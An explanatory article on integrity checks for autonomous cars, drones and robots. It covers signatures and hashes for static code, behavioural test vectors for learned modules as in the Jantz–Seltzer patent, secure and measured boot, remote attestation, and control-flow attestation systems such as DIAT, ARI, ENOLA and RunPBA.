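# Integrity checks for autonomous machines that combine fixed code with learned modules

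## Autonomous machines with fixed and learned parts

Self-driving cars, drones and robots combine static code with learned modules. Static code, such as the program that turns a chosen movement into steering and braking commands, should stay bit-for-bit identical between authorised updates. A learned module, such as an object detector, gets its behaviour from numbers that a computer worked out from examples. A machine, or somebody responsible for it, uses integrity checks to find out whether this software is still in the state it should be in. These checks test whether anything has altered the static code, but for a learned module, especially one that keeps learning in use, they may have to test whether its outputs are still acceptable.

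### One frame of data through one car

One example is a car driving through a town at 50 km/h as a cyclist crosses the road ahead. The car's layout comes from a patent, Jantz and Seltzer's *Methods and systems for validating an autonomous system* (2018), and is tidier than that of most cars now on the road.

Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) record the scene. Small processors inside the sensors clean up the readings, and a 3-D extraction stage turns them into a cloud of points. These steps use signal processing and geometry, which engineers can write as static code. The output is roughly 10 gigabytes per second by the patent's estimate.

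A neural network, the first learned module in the chain, then groups the points into objects. Its output needs about a tenth of the bandwidth of its input. One group is about as tall as a person and is twelve metres ahead. A classifier, also a learned module, labels this group "cyclist".

The next stage compares the labelled object with earlier frames to work out how it is moving, and estimates how much danger it presents. A bicycle passing directly in front of the car gets a high threat level, while an oncoming car behind a barrier gets a low one. In the patent's design, some of the threat information for this stage comes from training, and programmers write the rest in advance.

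Movement and threat level go to the arbiter, the static code that decides what the car does. It applies rules such as "if a pedestrian is in front of the car, slow down and stop" and outputs a command to brake, accelerate or turn. Controllers in the brakes and steering, also static code, carry out the command. By this point the data stream has shrunk to about 10 kilobytes per second, a millionth of what entered. The learned modules have done nearly all the interpretation, and the arbiter receives only their summary. If the classifier labels the cyclist as a shadow, the car will drive on even if the arbiter works perfectly.

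Production cars differ in which parts are fixed and which are learned. The driver-assistance software openpilot, from the company comma.ai, comes close to the patent's division. A learned model proposes how to steer, and a small body of fixed code on a separate device limits which commands reach the car. According to the company's post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, none of the system's functional safety depends on the neural network. At full permitted steering, the car takes about 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways, according to the documentation page *Safety*. This gives an attentive driver time to take over, but the limit would be a much weaker guarantee in a car without a driver.

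Waymo's driverless robotaxis use learning at much later stages of processing. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one learned component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data and another, a vision-language model, that interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car. A separate validation layer then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Although this layer resembles the patent's arbiter, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes it as "AI-based". The models are still surrounded by static code. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) lists orchestration, data movement and logging among the critical tasks that involve no machine learning.

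Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Such a network may contain no separate classifier for engineers to test, so they have to check the driving itself. As a compromise, the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end system in parallel with a classical safety stack, as Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*.

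### Weights, hashes, signatures and monitors

A neural network is a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs x₁, x₂, … by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Suppose a unit has inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −0.2, a constant of zero, and a function f that leaves positive numbers unchanged. Its output is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the right answer is 1, a training program reduces the error by adjusting the weights, say to 0.58 and −0.08, and the output rises to 0.92. Training repeats this over many examples and, in a large network, many weights. It changes the weights but not the program that does the multiplying.

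An engineer could therefore read every line of that program without finding out whether the network recognises cyclists. Khlaaf and Ryan make the general point in *Verification of the learned model* that the design of a machine-learning system determines how it will learn, but not what it will learn. What a check can do with the weights depends heavily on whether they stay frozen after training or keep changing in the car.

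Programs and files of learned weights are both stored as strings of bits. A cryptographic hash function takes a string of any length and computes a short, fixed-length string called a digest, which serves as the file's fingerprint. NIST's *hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, gives the two properties that matter. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a digest chosen in advance, or two different inputs with the same digest. Changing a single bit of the braking program produces a completely different digest.

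Someone who can replace the program may also be able to replace the digest stored beside it. A digital signature lets the car detect this. The manufacturer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It computes the program's digest and uses the private key to turn it into a signature. The car later recomputes the digest and uses the public key to check whether the signature fits. If it does, the holder of the private key signed this program and nobody has changed it since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) warns that the scheme depends on the private key staying secret, and that using a conforming signature algorithm does not make the product around it secure.

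Hashes and signatures check software in storage or memory. A runtime monitor checks the system while it operates, and can raise an alarm or intervene. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, describe monitors that observe a system's inputs, internal states, outputs and surroundings. In the example car, a monitor might compare the planned path with the raw lidar distances and brake if the path runs through something solid, however the classifier has labeled it. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a small rover with a monitor and a simple backup controller, both isolated from the neural network, which they treated as untrustworthy.

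### Code integrity and behavioural integrity

Software has code integrity if it is identical, bit for bit, to what its authorised issuer released. A check computes the digest of the installed software and compares it with the digest that the issuer signed. Since nobody can feasibly construct two different strings of bits with the same digest, a match is very strong evidence that the installed software is identical to the release.

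A module has behavioural integrity if its outputs stay within a stated acceptable set for stated inputs or conditions. If X is the set of stated inputs and A(x) is the set of acceptable outputs for input x, a module that computes the function m has behavioural integrity when m(x) lies in A(x) for every x in X. For the cyclist, A(x) might contain every output that places the cyclist within half a metre of the true position.

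Behavioural integrity is defined only once someone has chosen X and A. For example, a detector that fails can pass if the tolerance is widened to five metres. Two detectors with different weights can both have behavioural integrity, and one detector can have it for daylight scenes but not for night scenes. Passing a test may not establish the property, because X may contain far more inputs than anyone can run.

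A matching hash is no evidence that a module behaves well, and a module that learns in use will stop matching its hash even if no one has attacked it.

Three other properties are easy to confuse with the two kinds of integrity.

Correctness means that software does what it should. Khlaaf and Ryan mention a case in which a "not a number" error, the result of an invalid calculation, caused uncontrolled acceleration. If a manufacturer had signed and shipped that code, every copy would have had perfect code integrity and the same dangerous bug. Behavioural integrity is closer to correctness but does not guarantee it. If X contains no night scenes, a detector may pass on every scene in X, and so have intact behavioural integrity, but still miss cyclists after dark.

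Software is authentic if it comes from its claimed source. A garage might download a brake update, and the digest to compare it with, from the same counterfeit website. The digests would match, so the file arrived undamaged, but the manufacturer never released it. The update would lack code integrity as defined here, because the definition requires an authorised issuer. A check therefore needs a signature as well as a hash. Authentic software can also lose its integrity, since a flipped bit changes a genuine program without changing its origin. Behavioural integrity does not depend on origin, so a detector from an unknown supplier has it if its outputs on the stated inputs are acceptable.

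Safety means that the whole machine avoids harm. Suppose the arbiter is unmodified and the detector locates the cyclist to within ten centimetres, but the answer arrives 0.3 seconds late because the graphics processor was busy. At 50 km/h the car travels about four metres in that time. If the acceptable set covers only positions and labels, both integrity properties hold, and the car may still hit the cyclist. Such a delay is plausible because, as Nesti and colleagues point out, graphics processors cut the average response time of neural networks but make individual response times highly variable. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue more broadly that strong test results for one model do not establish that the machine around it behaves correctly or fails safely.

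### What can go wrong

Signatures were designed to detect malicious changes. An intruder who reverses the arbiter's rule for pedestrians, so that the car accelerates when it should stop, has to alter the arbiter's bits, which then no longer match the signature. Weights are harder to protect. Jantz and Seltzer describe a car whose altered weights make real hazards vanish from the output and put a phantom object in the lane, so that the car swerves towards people on the pavement. A hash exposes the change if those weights were supposed to stay fixed, but if the network was still learning, the hash would have changed anyway, and the tampering has to be detected from the outputs.

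Even without an intruder, a failing memory chip can corrupt a stored program by flipping a bit, and a hash check will detect the change. But some accidents happen later, such as when weights are loaded. Khlaaf and Ryan ran a commercial bug-finding tool over the source code of YOLO, a widely used object detector, and found many places where the program released memory without checking that it was valid to do so. They write that the network could load wrong but plausible weights as a result. A hash of the weight file taken before loading would still match, but running the loaded network on an input with a known answer might reveal the fault.

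A module can also learn the wrong thing, as in Jantz and Seltzer's example of a car that picks up unsafe habits from its owner. The learning process has worked as designed on bad material, without any malfunction or intrusion. Waymo deploys an improved model only after its safety review, which keeps one driver's habits out of the car. But if the review missed something bad the model had learned, the release would still be properly signed, and a code check would accept it.

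The remaining danger is that unchanged software encounters a situation nobody foresaw. Dario and colleagues distinguish conditions outside those the designers intended, such as fog too thick for the cameras, from inputs that fall within the intended conditions but differ from the training data, such as a cyclist towing a trailer of an unfamiliar shape. In both cases the hash still matches and the module produces the same outputs for stored test inputs as before, so only a check on live data might detect the problem. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs will still miss some failures, because networks sometimes make errors on scenes much like those in their training data. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) regard such rare faults as inevitable in learned components and pair those components with safety monitors simple enough to verify.

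## A scheme that runs both checks

Jantz and Seltzer, whose patent supplied the layout of the example car, designed such a car to check its static code by signature and its learned modules by their behaviour, and to drive itself only if both pass. They filed the patent in December 2015 for Nagravision, a Swiss company that makes security systems for pay television, and the US patent office granted it in September 2018. The patent is an early and explicit description of the paired checks, but Jantz and Seltzer report no prototype or experiment, and they do not estimate how often the checks would catch a fault or stop a car that has none.

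The scheme reflects a background in television. A set-top box has to protect its own keys and software because it sits in the home of a customer who may want to tamper with it. A privately owned car is in much the same position, and Jantz and Seltzer suggest that its cameras could run the same access-control software as set-top boxes.

### From start-up to permission to drive

A protected processor, the "secure core", runs the checks. It is the trusted component, so the checks depend on its soundness and are worthless if an intruder controls it.

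When the owner switches on the car, the secure core performs a secure boot, verifying its own start-up software before running it. It then checks the signature on the arbiter. If the signature is invalid, the car will not drive itself.

The secure core then checks the learned modules. It fetches a test vector, a stored input for which the designers have worked out the acceptable responses. This might be a few seconds of camera and lidar data in which a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The test vector and its acceptance range, the set of outputs that count as a pass, are both signed and encrypted, so the secure core verifies their signatures and decrypts them.

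The learned modules process the test vector as if it came from the sensors. They might detect a pedestrian eight metres ahead, moving left, and assign a high threat level. Their output goes to a car simulator, a program that calculates how the car would move in response. The simulator uses stored characteristics of an ideal car, presumably including its braking power. The secure core then compares the simulated movement with the acceptance range. For a stop sign, the range might require the car to brake harder than a set threshold. Other ranges in the patent cover how far the car steers, how it brakes in bad weather and whether it turns on its headlights.

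Jantz and Seltzer do not specify whether the braking command comes from the real arbiter or from a copy of its rules inside the simulator. This matters because some faults arise in the connection between two modules that each work correctly. If the learned modules report distances in metres and the arbiter reads them as feet, only a test that includes the real arbiter will reveal the mistake.

The simulator appears in the patent's description but in none of its fifteen claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent legally protects. The claims describe comparing the learned module's own output with the acceptance range. Three of them apply this check to single modules: the network that groups points into objects, the classifier, and the module that assesses threats. For example, the secure core could give the classifier a ready-made group of points and check whether it outputs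 "cyclist".

Testing modules one at a time shows which of them is faulty. Testing in the simulator makes it possible to accept errors that don't affect the driving. Suppose a detector places a pedestrian 60 centimetres too far to the left. It fails the module test if the acceptance range is half a metre, but the simulated car may still stop in time.

### The rule for permitting autonomy

The decision at the end is a logical AND. Let C be true if the signature on the static code is valid, and let B be true if the response to the test vector is acceptable. Then

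permit autonomy = C AND B

If m is the function that the learned module computes, S the simulator, x the test vector and A(x) its acceptance range, B is true when S(m(x)) lies in A(x). In the claims, which leave out the simulator, m(x) itself has to lie in A(x). The whole procedure looks like this:

```
if the signature on the static code is invalid:
    disable autonomy and exit

choose a test vector at random
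if the signature on the test vector or its range is invalid:
    disable autonomy and exit

decrypt the test vector and its range
report  = learned_module(test vector)
outcome = car_simulator(report)

if outcome is within the range:
    permit autonomy
else:
    disable autonomy
```

Disabling autonomy can mean leaving the car to a human driver or shutting it down. The main claim permits autonomy only after a test with a verified test vector, so an invalid vector also disables autonomy. A corrupted test file will therefore disable autonomy even when the driving software works correctly.

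Because both checks have to pass, a false alarm from either one disables autonomy. A signature check on intact code should almost never fail, but a behavioural check might fail more often, since a healthy module's behaviour can fall just outside a range that is too narrow. In a fleet of 100,000 cars that each start four times a day, one false alarm in every 10,000 starts would disable autonomy in 40 healthy cars every day. The operator could widen the ranges to prevent this, but more faulty modules would then pass.

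The main claim in Jantz and Seltzer's patent application, published in June 2017, covered any method that ran a code check and a behaviour check on the same autonomous system. The encrypted and signed test vector, the acceptance range and the AND rule appeared only in narrower claims. The granted version puts all three into the main claim, so it protects this combination and not the general idea of pairing the checks.

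### Why the learned module goes unsigned

Jantz and Seltzer exempt the dynamic module from the signature check because it may keep learning, which would invalidate any signature made beforehand. The car could sign its own weights after each update, but that signature would show only that the car had saved them, even if the update was a bad one.

This argument applies to modules that learn in use, not to neural networks as such, and the patent makes this distinction. The car also keeps a default copy of the learned module for resets. Because this copy does not learn, the secure core can check its signature.

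Because of the exemption, anyone who alters the weights of the dynamic module needs only to keep its responses to the test vectors within range. Jantz and Seltzer worry that an intruder could reprogram a vision system to crash only into particular buildings or people, and that this might go unnoticed for years. Their test vectors show common traffic situations such as stop signs, oncoming cars and crossing pedestrians. If none of them contains the target, the altered module passes every test. They propose the same security measures as for the sensors, along with audits and code reviews.

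They also describe malware in the steering controller that waits for a specific sequence of turns. It is just as hard to notice while it waits, but because it sits in static code, the signature check detects it at the next start-up, even if it has never been active.

### Secret tests in an unpredictable order

An intruder who could rewrite the test vectors or acceptance ranges could defeat the check, for example by widening the range for a crossing pedestrian to include "does not brake". Jantz and Seltzer give this risk as their reason for storing the vectors and ranges securely.

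A signature alone would reveal such a modification. Encryption also keeps the test vectors secret. An intruder who can read them can adjust the altered weights until the module responds acceptably to those scenes but behaves differently in all others. This protection is limited because the module has to receive each test vector in decrypted form, so an intruder who already controls the module, or the memory it uses, can record the tests as they arrive. The manufacturer could respond by sending new ones, and one of the claims covers delivering test vectors and ranges in a secure update.

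Jantz and Seltzer claim random selection separately but give no reason for it. The likely reason is that a fixed test is easy to prepare for. If the car ran the same stop-sign scene at every start-up, an altered module would only have to handle that scene correctly to pass. With a random choice from a thousand vectors, it has to handle nearly all of them correctly to be reasonably sure of passing. Random selection also spreads the testing over the whole collection without making the driver wait for a thousand tests at each start-up. The patent also allows the secure core to alter a selected vector, for example by changing the light, as long as it adjusts the acceptance range to match.

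### Testing while the car drives

If the checks ran only at start-up, a robotaxi that drove for ten hours could develop a memory fault or learn something wrong in the second hour, and the checks would not detect it until the next start. Jantz and Seltzer therefore allow both checks to run during driving as well. For the behavioural check, the secure core injects a test vector into the real sensor data. The learned modules process the mixture, the result goes to the simulator, and the secure core compares the outcome with the acceptance range as before.

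The car must not react to these tests on the road. If a test adds a child to the lidar data, the real brakes must not engage for that child, because the driver behind may hit the car if it stops. The brakes must still respond as usual to everything real in the same data. The patent does not explain how to separate the added objects from the real ones.

The car discards the modified sensor data so that the dynamic module cannot learn from it. Otherwise the module would adjust its weights to events that never happened, and a car that tested itself often enough might start to predict a child behind every parked van. Training on the test vectors would also make the tests less reliable, because the module could respond well to them without having improved at anything else.

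The test data may have to be deleted from more than one place. In the patent's layout, the stage that works out how objects are moving compares each frame with stored earlier ones. If a test frame stays in that store, the child in it will seem to have vanished by the next real frame, and the calculated movements could be wrong. The test also takes time on a busy processor. A camera that records 30 frames per second gives the learned modules 33 milliseconds for each frame, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 46 centimetres. If the test replaces a real frame, the car gets no new information over that distance. Running the test alongside the real frame requires spare computing power.

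### A child five feet ahead

The most detailed example in the patent is a test vector in which a child runs across the road from right to left, 5 feet in front of the car. To pass the test, the car must brake to a stop within 4 feet. It may also steer up to 10 degrees to the right, behind the child, if the child keeps running, or to the left if the child stops and turns back.

The example does not mention the car's speed. If a car travels at speed v, brakes with a constant deceleration a and starts braking after a delay t, its stopping distance is

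d = vt + v²/(2a)

A deceleration of 8 m/s² is hard braking on a dry road. At that rate, a car that reacts instantly can stop within four feet (1.22 metres) from at most √(2 × 8 × 1.22), or about 4.4 m/s (16 km/h). If the car takes 0.3 seconds to react, the limit drops to 2.6 m/s, a little over 9 km/h.

At 50 km/h, the car needs 12 metres to stop even if it reacts instantly. Even a perfect module would fail this test, because stopping within 4 feet would take about ten times as much braking force as the tyres can provide. At a walking pace of 1.5 m/s, the test is too easy. The car needs only 14 centimetres to stop, so a module could detect the child 0.7 seconds late and still pass. At 50 km/h, the same delay would add nearly ten metres to the stopping distance.

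The acceptance range therefore needs a stated speed, and preferably a road surface and reaction time. "From 4 m/s on dry asphalt, stop within 4 feet" is a usable test. At higher speeds, where no car could avoid the child by braking, the designers could instead require the car to reach a certain deceleration within a certain time. Jantz and Seltzer's stop-sign example comes close to this, since it sets a threshold for deceleration rather than distance.

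### Comparing outputs with a hash

The secure core must also decide whether an output lies within the acceptance range. Jantz and Seltzer write that it may use various algorithms for this, and their examples are cryptographic hash functions, including the MD and SHA families and Whirlpool.

Comparing hash digests can show whether two outputs are equal, but it cannot directly show whether an output lies between two limits. Suppose the simulated car stops after 3.2 feet in one test and 3.3 feet in the next. Both results are within the 4-foot limit, but their digests are unrelated, and neither digest shows whether the distance was less than 4 feet.

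Checking that the stopping distance is at most 122 centimetres and the steering angle at most 10 degrees takes two comparisons and no hashing. Storing the digest of every acceptable output would also work. If the secure core rounds the distance to whole centimetres and the angle to tenths of a degree, there are 123 acceptable distances and 101 acceptable angles, so the list would need 12,423 digests. For a module that reports the positions of a dozen objects, the list would be too long to store.

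The signatures on the code, the test vectors and the ranges all rely on hashing. Designers could also use hashing to check the output of a network with frozen weights, if they wanted its response to a test vector to be exactly the same every time. But this check would reject the variation that the patent introduced acceptance ranges to allow, and a dynamic module would soon fail it.

### The simulator as judge

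The simulator turns a report about objects into an outcome that people can judge, such as whether the car stopped before it reached the child. If the simulator is inaccurate, the verdict can be wrong.

A simulator might assume a deceleration of 8 m/s² when the real car's worn tyres manage only 4 m/s² on a wet road. If both approach the child at 4 m/s, the simulated car stops after 1 metre, within the 4-foot limit, and passes. The real car needs 2 metres and hits the child, who is 1.5 metres away. Jantz and Seltzer encrypt the car characteristics that the simulator uses, which makes them harder for an intruder to tamper with but doesn't keep them accurate as the car ages. If the simulator instead underestimated the car's braking, the check could fail a healthy module and ground the car.

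In the child example, the correct steering depends on what the child does next, so the test has to unfold over time. Once the simulated car brakes or turns, its cameras' view of the scene would no longer match the stored recording. To test more than the car's first reaction, the simulator would have to generate new camera and lidar data at every step, realistic enough for the learned modules to respond as they would on the road. Such a simulator would be a far larger program than one that calculates stopping distances, and it would run inside the trusted part of the car, where designers usually want as little code as possible.

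The claims leave out the simulator, which avoids these problems. The designers then have to decide in advance, separately for each test vector, which errors in a module's output are dangerous.

### Later designs

Several later patents also feed known inputs to a driving network. Most of them look for hardware faults or altered weights, and they show little sign of building on the Nagravision patent. *Method and device for generating test patterns and selecting optimized test patterns* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for the South Korean company StradVision. Its listed references include an academic method for detecting changed networks but not Jantz and Seltzer.

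Kim and colleagues start with random patterns, which do not have to resemble a road. A computer flips individual bits in the pattern or in the network's weights and keeps the pattern whose output is most sensitive to such changes. The selection is needed because small changes can disappear in rounding. In their example, a unit's products sum to 32, and the processor drops the last three binary digits, which leaves 4. If someone changes one weight from −13 to −12, the sum rises to 34, but the rounded result is still 4, so the pattern does not reveal the change.

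In the car, the chosen pattern sits beside the live camera image, and a band of zeros between them keeps the pattern from affecting the result for the real scene. This avoids the difficulty of telling test objects from real ones. The car then compares the pattern's part of the output with a stored reference, and any difference means that the weights or the input have changed. The check only detects change, so a network that had never learned to recognise cyclists would pass as long as nobody altered it, and one that had just learned to recognise them better would probably fail.

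*Using neural networks to perform fault detection in autonomous driving applications* (Bramley, Shirvani and Saxena, 2023), a patent of the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a system that gives a neural network inputs with known answers to detect faults in the hardware or software that runs it, including brief, intermittent ones. If the answers are wrong, the car shuts down the parts that depend on the network or switches to a redundant system. Thomas's *Real-time integrity check for GPU accelerated neural networks* describes a check that also inserts test data, with a random element, into the sensor stream during driving and compares the output with a predetermined one.

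*Functionally safe rationalization check for autonomous vehicle machine learning algorithms* (Garbacik, 2022) comes closer to a behavioural check. The car places a known input in one part of the live sensor data and uses the output to determine how accurate the driving feature is. Garbacik's abstract, like those of the NVIDIA and Thomas patents, does not describe a signature check on static code alongside the test.

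Köylü, Reinbrecht and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested a related idea in *Deterministic and Statistical Strategies to Protect ANNs against Fault Injection Attacks* (2021). They developed two detectors for faults that an attacker causes in a neural network. One examines the labels that the network gives to a reference input, and the other examines the activity of its neurons. They calibrated both under normal conditions before testing how well the detectors caught faults.

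*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) does the opposite of Jantz and Seltzer's exemption. It describes a small test vehicle, the QCar, whose control unit periodically computes a SHA-256 digest of its object detector's weights and compares it with a trusted digest in protected storage. If they differ, the vehicle switches to a backup perception module and restores the trusted files. The digest also covers the settings for how confident the detector must be and what each class of object is called. Someone could use these settings to relabel "person" as "shadow" without changing the weights. The check is possible because the detector's weights are meant to stay frozen.

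## Checking that control code is unmodified

The code half of Jantz and Seltzer's AND rule is a signature check on the arbiter. It examines the program's stored bits at one moment and reports the result only within the car. Other checks can give someone outside the car evidence that the code is unmodified, or monitor the program while it runs. They detect more, but they use more processor time and require trust in more hardware and software.

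### Before the program runs

In secure boot, each program checks the next one before starting it. When the owner switches on the car, the processor starts with a short program in read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite after the chip leaves the factory. This program contains the manufacturer's public key. It uses the key to check the signature on the bootloader, the program that loads everything else, and starts the bootloader only if the signature is valid. The bootloader then checks the operating system, and the operating system checks the arbiter. An intruder could alter the operating system so that it skips the check on the arbiter, but the altered operating system would then fail the bootloader's check.

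Measured boot records what started and leaves the judgement to someone else. Before each stage starts the next, it computes the next stage's digest d and sends it to a protected register, which combines d with its current content R:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ d)

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Software can extend the register in this way, but only a restart can reset it. The operating system records the arbiter's digest before the arbiter runs, so an altered arbiter cannot erase its own digest. The final value depends on every stage and their order, so one short string represents the whole start-up.

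On larger computers, the register usually sits in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which *SADAN* (Abera, Gunn and colleagues, 2019) describes as a dedicated microprocessor that stores both the recorded state and the keys for signing it. Small controllers often lack such a chip. Some of them divide a single processor into a secure side and a normal side, as Arm's TrustZone does, and the control program on the normal side cannot read the keys on the secure side. *RunPBA* (Cirne, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) describes how a manufacturer prepares such a controller. The device generates its own signing key on the secure side, and the manufacturer disables the debugging ports, which could otherwise give access to the memory.

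Checking a whole program delays start-up. A brake controller that hashes 20 megabytes per second, for example, would take 0.2 seconds to check a 4-megabyte program at every start. Kaster (2024) writes in *Automotive Software Attestation* that low-power car controllers do not have time to check every memory cell at start-up and still meet their safety requirements. Kaster's solution is to take fingerprints of slices that run across the blocks of memory.

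Suppose a slice contains every eighth byte. If an intruder changes eight bytes in a row, one of them must be in the slice, but a change to a single byte has a seven-in-eight chance of going undetected. If the controller picks one of the eight slices at random at each start, a single-byte change still has about a 26% chance of going undetected for ten starts in a row.

A valid signature shows that the manufacturer released the program, but the release may be years old. An intruder could install an old version with a known bug, and its signature would still be valid. To prevent this, the car can keep the lowest acceptable version number in protected memory. Secure boot ends once the program starts, so it cannot detect changes to the program during the drive.

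### Convincing someone outside the car

Remote attestation gives an outside party evidence of whether a machine has passed its own checks, which that party cannot observe directly. The outside party might be a fleet operator checking a car, or a drone about to fly in formation with another drone. The device that has to show its state is called the prover, and the party that judges that state is called the verifier.

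The verifier begins by sending a challenge, a random number c that it has not used before. The prover's trusted component measures the software, or reads the register from measured boot, and obtains a measurement m. It signs m and c together with a protected key K and replies with

report = (m, Sig_K(m, c))

The verifier checks that the signature is valid and covers the verifier's own challenge, then looks for the digest m in a list of acceptable digests. The machine passes if all these checks succeed. Without the challenge, an intruder could record a good report, alter the software, and then send the recording.

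In a network of cars with no central authority, a malicious car could falsely accuse healthy ones of failing attestation. Abera and colleagues propose that a jury of several randomly chosen members judge each accusation. Each juror checks the accused car, and the jury agrees on a verdict. If the accusation is false, the jury then examines the accuser.

An attestation report describes the software only at the moment of measurement. If an operator attests a robotaxi at 8:00 and 9:00, an intruder can alter the software at 8:10 and restore it at 8:50 without either report showing the change. More frequent measurements leave less time for such changes, but they don't help against an intruder who never changes the code.

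### How unmodified code can run wrongly

When one part of a program calls another, the processor often has to store the address where it should continue afterwards. This return address is usually in writable memory, with the program's working data. A hash of the program does not cover that memory, because its contents change constantly.

Suppose a drone's radio code copies each incoming message into a 64-byte buffer without checking the message's length. An 80-byte message overflows the buffer and may overwrite the return address. If it does, the processor continues at whatever address the sender put there when the radio code finishes.

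An attacker can do damage using only the instructions already on the drone. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ARI*, give the example of an attacker who takes over a delivery drone's video-processing code and jumps from there to the command that releases the package in mid-flight. Every instruction that runs is the manufacturer's own, and the program's digest still matches the expected value.

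Control-flow attestation is designed to detect such jumps. Engineers first map the program as a control-flow graph. The nodes are blocks of instructions that run from start to finish without branching, and the edges are the permitted jumps between them. In the simplest version, extra instructions in the program report every jump to the trusted component, which signs the record and sends it to the verifier. The verifier checks whether each jump is an edge in the graph. In the example, no edge leads from video processing to the release command, so the verifier detects the intrusion.

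An intruder may also change only the data and leave the path intact. Suppose the arbiter brakes for anything closer than a stored limit of 20 metres, and an intruder changes the limit to 2. When a pedestrian appears 12 metres ahead, the arbiter does not brake. It follows a permitted path, because it takes the same path whenever the road is clear.

The execution path sometimes reveals that a machine acted wrongly. *ENOLA* (Armanuzzaman, Kirda and Zhao, 2025) describes a syringe pump whose motor loop runs 68 times for a dose of 0.010 millilitres and 75 times for 0.011. A verifier that knows the requested dose can count the repetitions and detect when the pump gives too much.

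Where there is no such clue, the device has to protect the data itself. *OAT* covers both hijacked paths and attacks on data alone, which it groups under "operation execution integrity". One method is to keep a protected copy of each critical variable, such as the arbiter's braking limit, and compare the variable with its copy whenever the program reads it. However, this comparison cannot detect a false value that the program stored in the normal way, such as a distance from a spoofed sensor.

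### The cost of following a program

*DIAT* (Abera, Bahmani and colleagues, 2019) reduces the overhead of control-flow attestation by recording only the code that produces a particular piece of data. The drones in the paper send each other their positions, each with signed evidence of how the sender's software produced it. On the Pixhawk flight controller, 13 software modules run while the drone generates new GPS coordinates, but only the GPS module produces them. Attesting that module takes 835 milliseconds, compared with almost 40 seconds for all 13.

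They also shortened the record of the path by counting how often each jump occurred instead of listing every jump. The GPS module makes 22,249 jumps, which would take up 178 kilobytes as a list. Only 173 of them are distinct, so a table of counts needs 2.8 kilobytes, but it doesn't show the order of the jumps.

The receiving drone then takes another 849 milliseconds to verify the evidence. At 10 metres per second, the sender travels about 17 metres between the start of attestation and the end of verification. The method also saves very little when most of the software contributes to the data, as with the battery status, for which 12 of the 13 running modules are relevant.

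*Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) covers a related form of evidence, the proof of execution. A proof of execution shows that a particular program ran on a small controller, even if the controller may be compromised, and can protect a sensor reading from the moment the device takes it.

Wang and colleagues wanted evidence about a drone's entire mission, including whether its software met its deadlines. The ArduCopter flight software produces more than 3.1 million control-flow events per second. Applying existing methods directly added 522% to the runtime, enough to stop the drone from flying. The fast control loop runs 400 times per second, so each round must finish within 2.5 milliseconds, but a round that normally takes 1 millisecond would take more than 6.

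Their system, ARI, therefore divides the software into isolated compartments. It records detailed behaviour only in the critical ones, along with the time and direction of every transfer between compartments. Without the isolation, a fault in unrecorded video code could spread to the flight controls. When a critical compartment held the attitude controller, which keeps the drone level, the overhead fell to 10.7% and no task missed its deadline. Wang and colleagues compare ARI to an aircraft's flight recorder. If the drone has a poor connection, the log may reach the verifier only after landing, too late to save the package.

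ENOLA is meant for much smaller processors and keeps the report short. It records which blocks of the program ran and how often, and adds two running codes that summarise the path. The report's size depends on how many different blocks are recorded. Two of the test programs each make about 4 million jumps, but one has 3 recorded blocks and a 32-byte report, while the other has 73 and a 592-byte report. Across a standard set of test programs, the average report was 397 bytes, compared with 21,009 for an earlier scheme called Blast.

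With ENOLA, moving the syringe took only 1.3% longer, but the standard test programs took roughly 280% to 430% longer on average, depending on how the compiler had optimised them. Because the report is short, the verifier may have to search through many possible paths to find one that fits it. Armanuzzaman and colleagues assume that the verifier is a powerful computer, so the scheme suits a drone that reports to a ground station better than two drones that check each other.

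RunPBA has a much lower overhead, 1.1% on one set of test programs and 4.7% on another, because it does not record the path. It uses a feature of some recent Arm processors that computes a short code from each return address and a secret key. Before the program returns to an address, the processor checks whether the address still matches its code. When the program jumps to an address it calculated while running, it must also land on a specially marked instruction.

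If a check fails, RunPBA stops the normal program, saves the location of the fault on the secure side and marks the device as compromised in its next attestation report. Stopping at the first failure prevents an intruder from guessing codes repeatedly, but a drone in flight would need something else to take over the controls. An intruder can still pass the check by stringing together whole functions, because every function begins with a valid landing point, though Cirne and colleagues consider such attacks difficult in practice.

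A newer system, *ARTO* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), has the vehicle run a quick, partial check of its path and leaves the complete check to a remote verifier. ARTO also protects critical variables. In tests on autopilots for robotic vehicles, its overhead stayed within real-time limits.

### Programs split between two processors

These systems track code running on a central processor (CPU), but neural networks usually run on a graphics processor (GPU). The CPU program chooses a GPU program, called a kernel, and launches it with settings such as the number of parallel threads. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tracks execution on both processors and the launches that connect them.

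Hashing each kernel would not be enough, because an intruder can also overwrite return addresses in GPU programs or make the CPU launch the wrong kernel. Lindenmeier and colleagues imagine an attacker replacing a robot's obstacle detector with another genuine network from the same robot, which outputs "no obstacle" for most inputs. Both networks have correct hashes, and each processor follows a permitted path.

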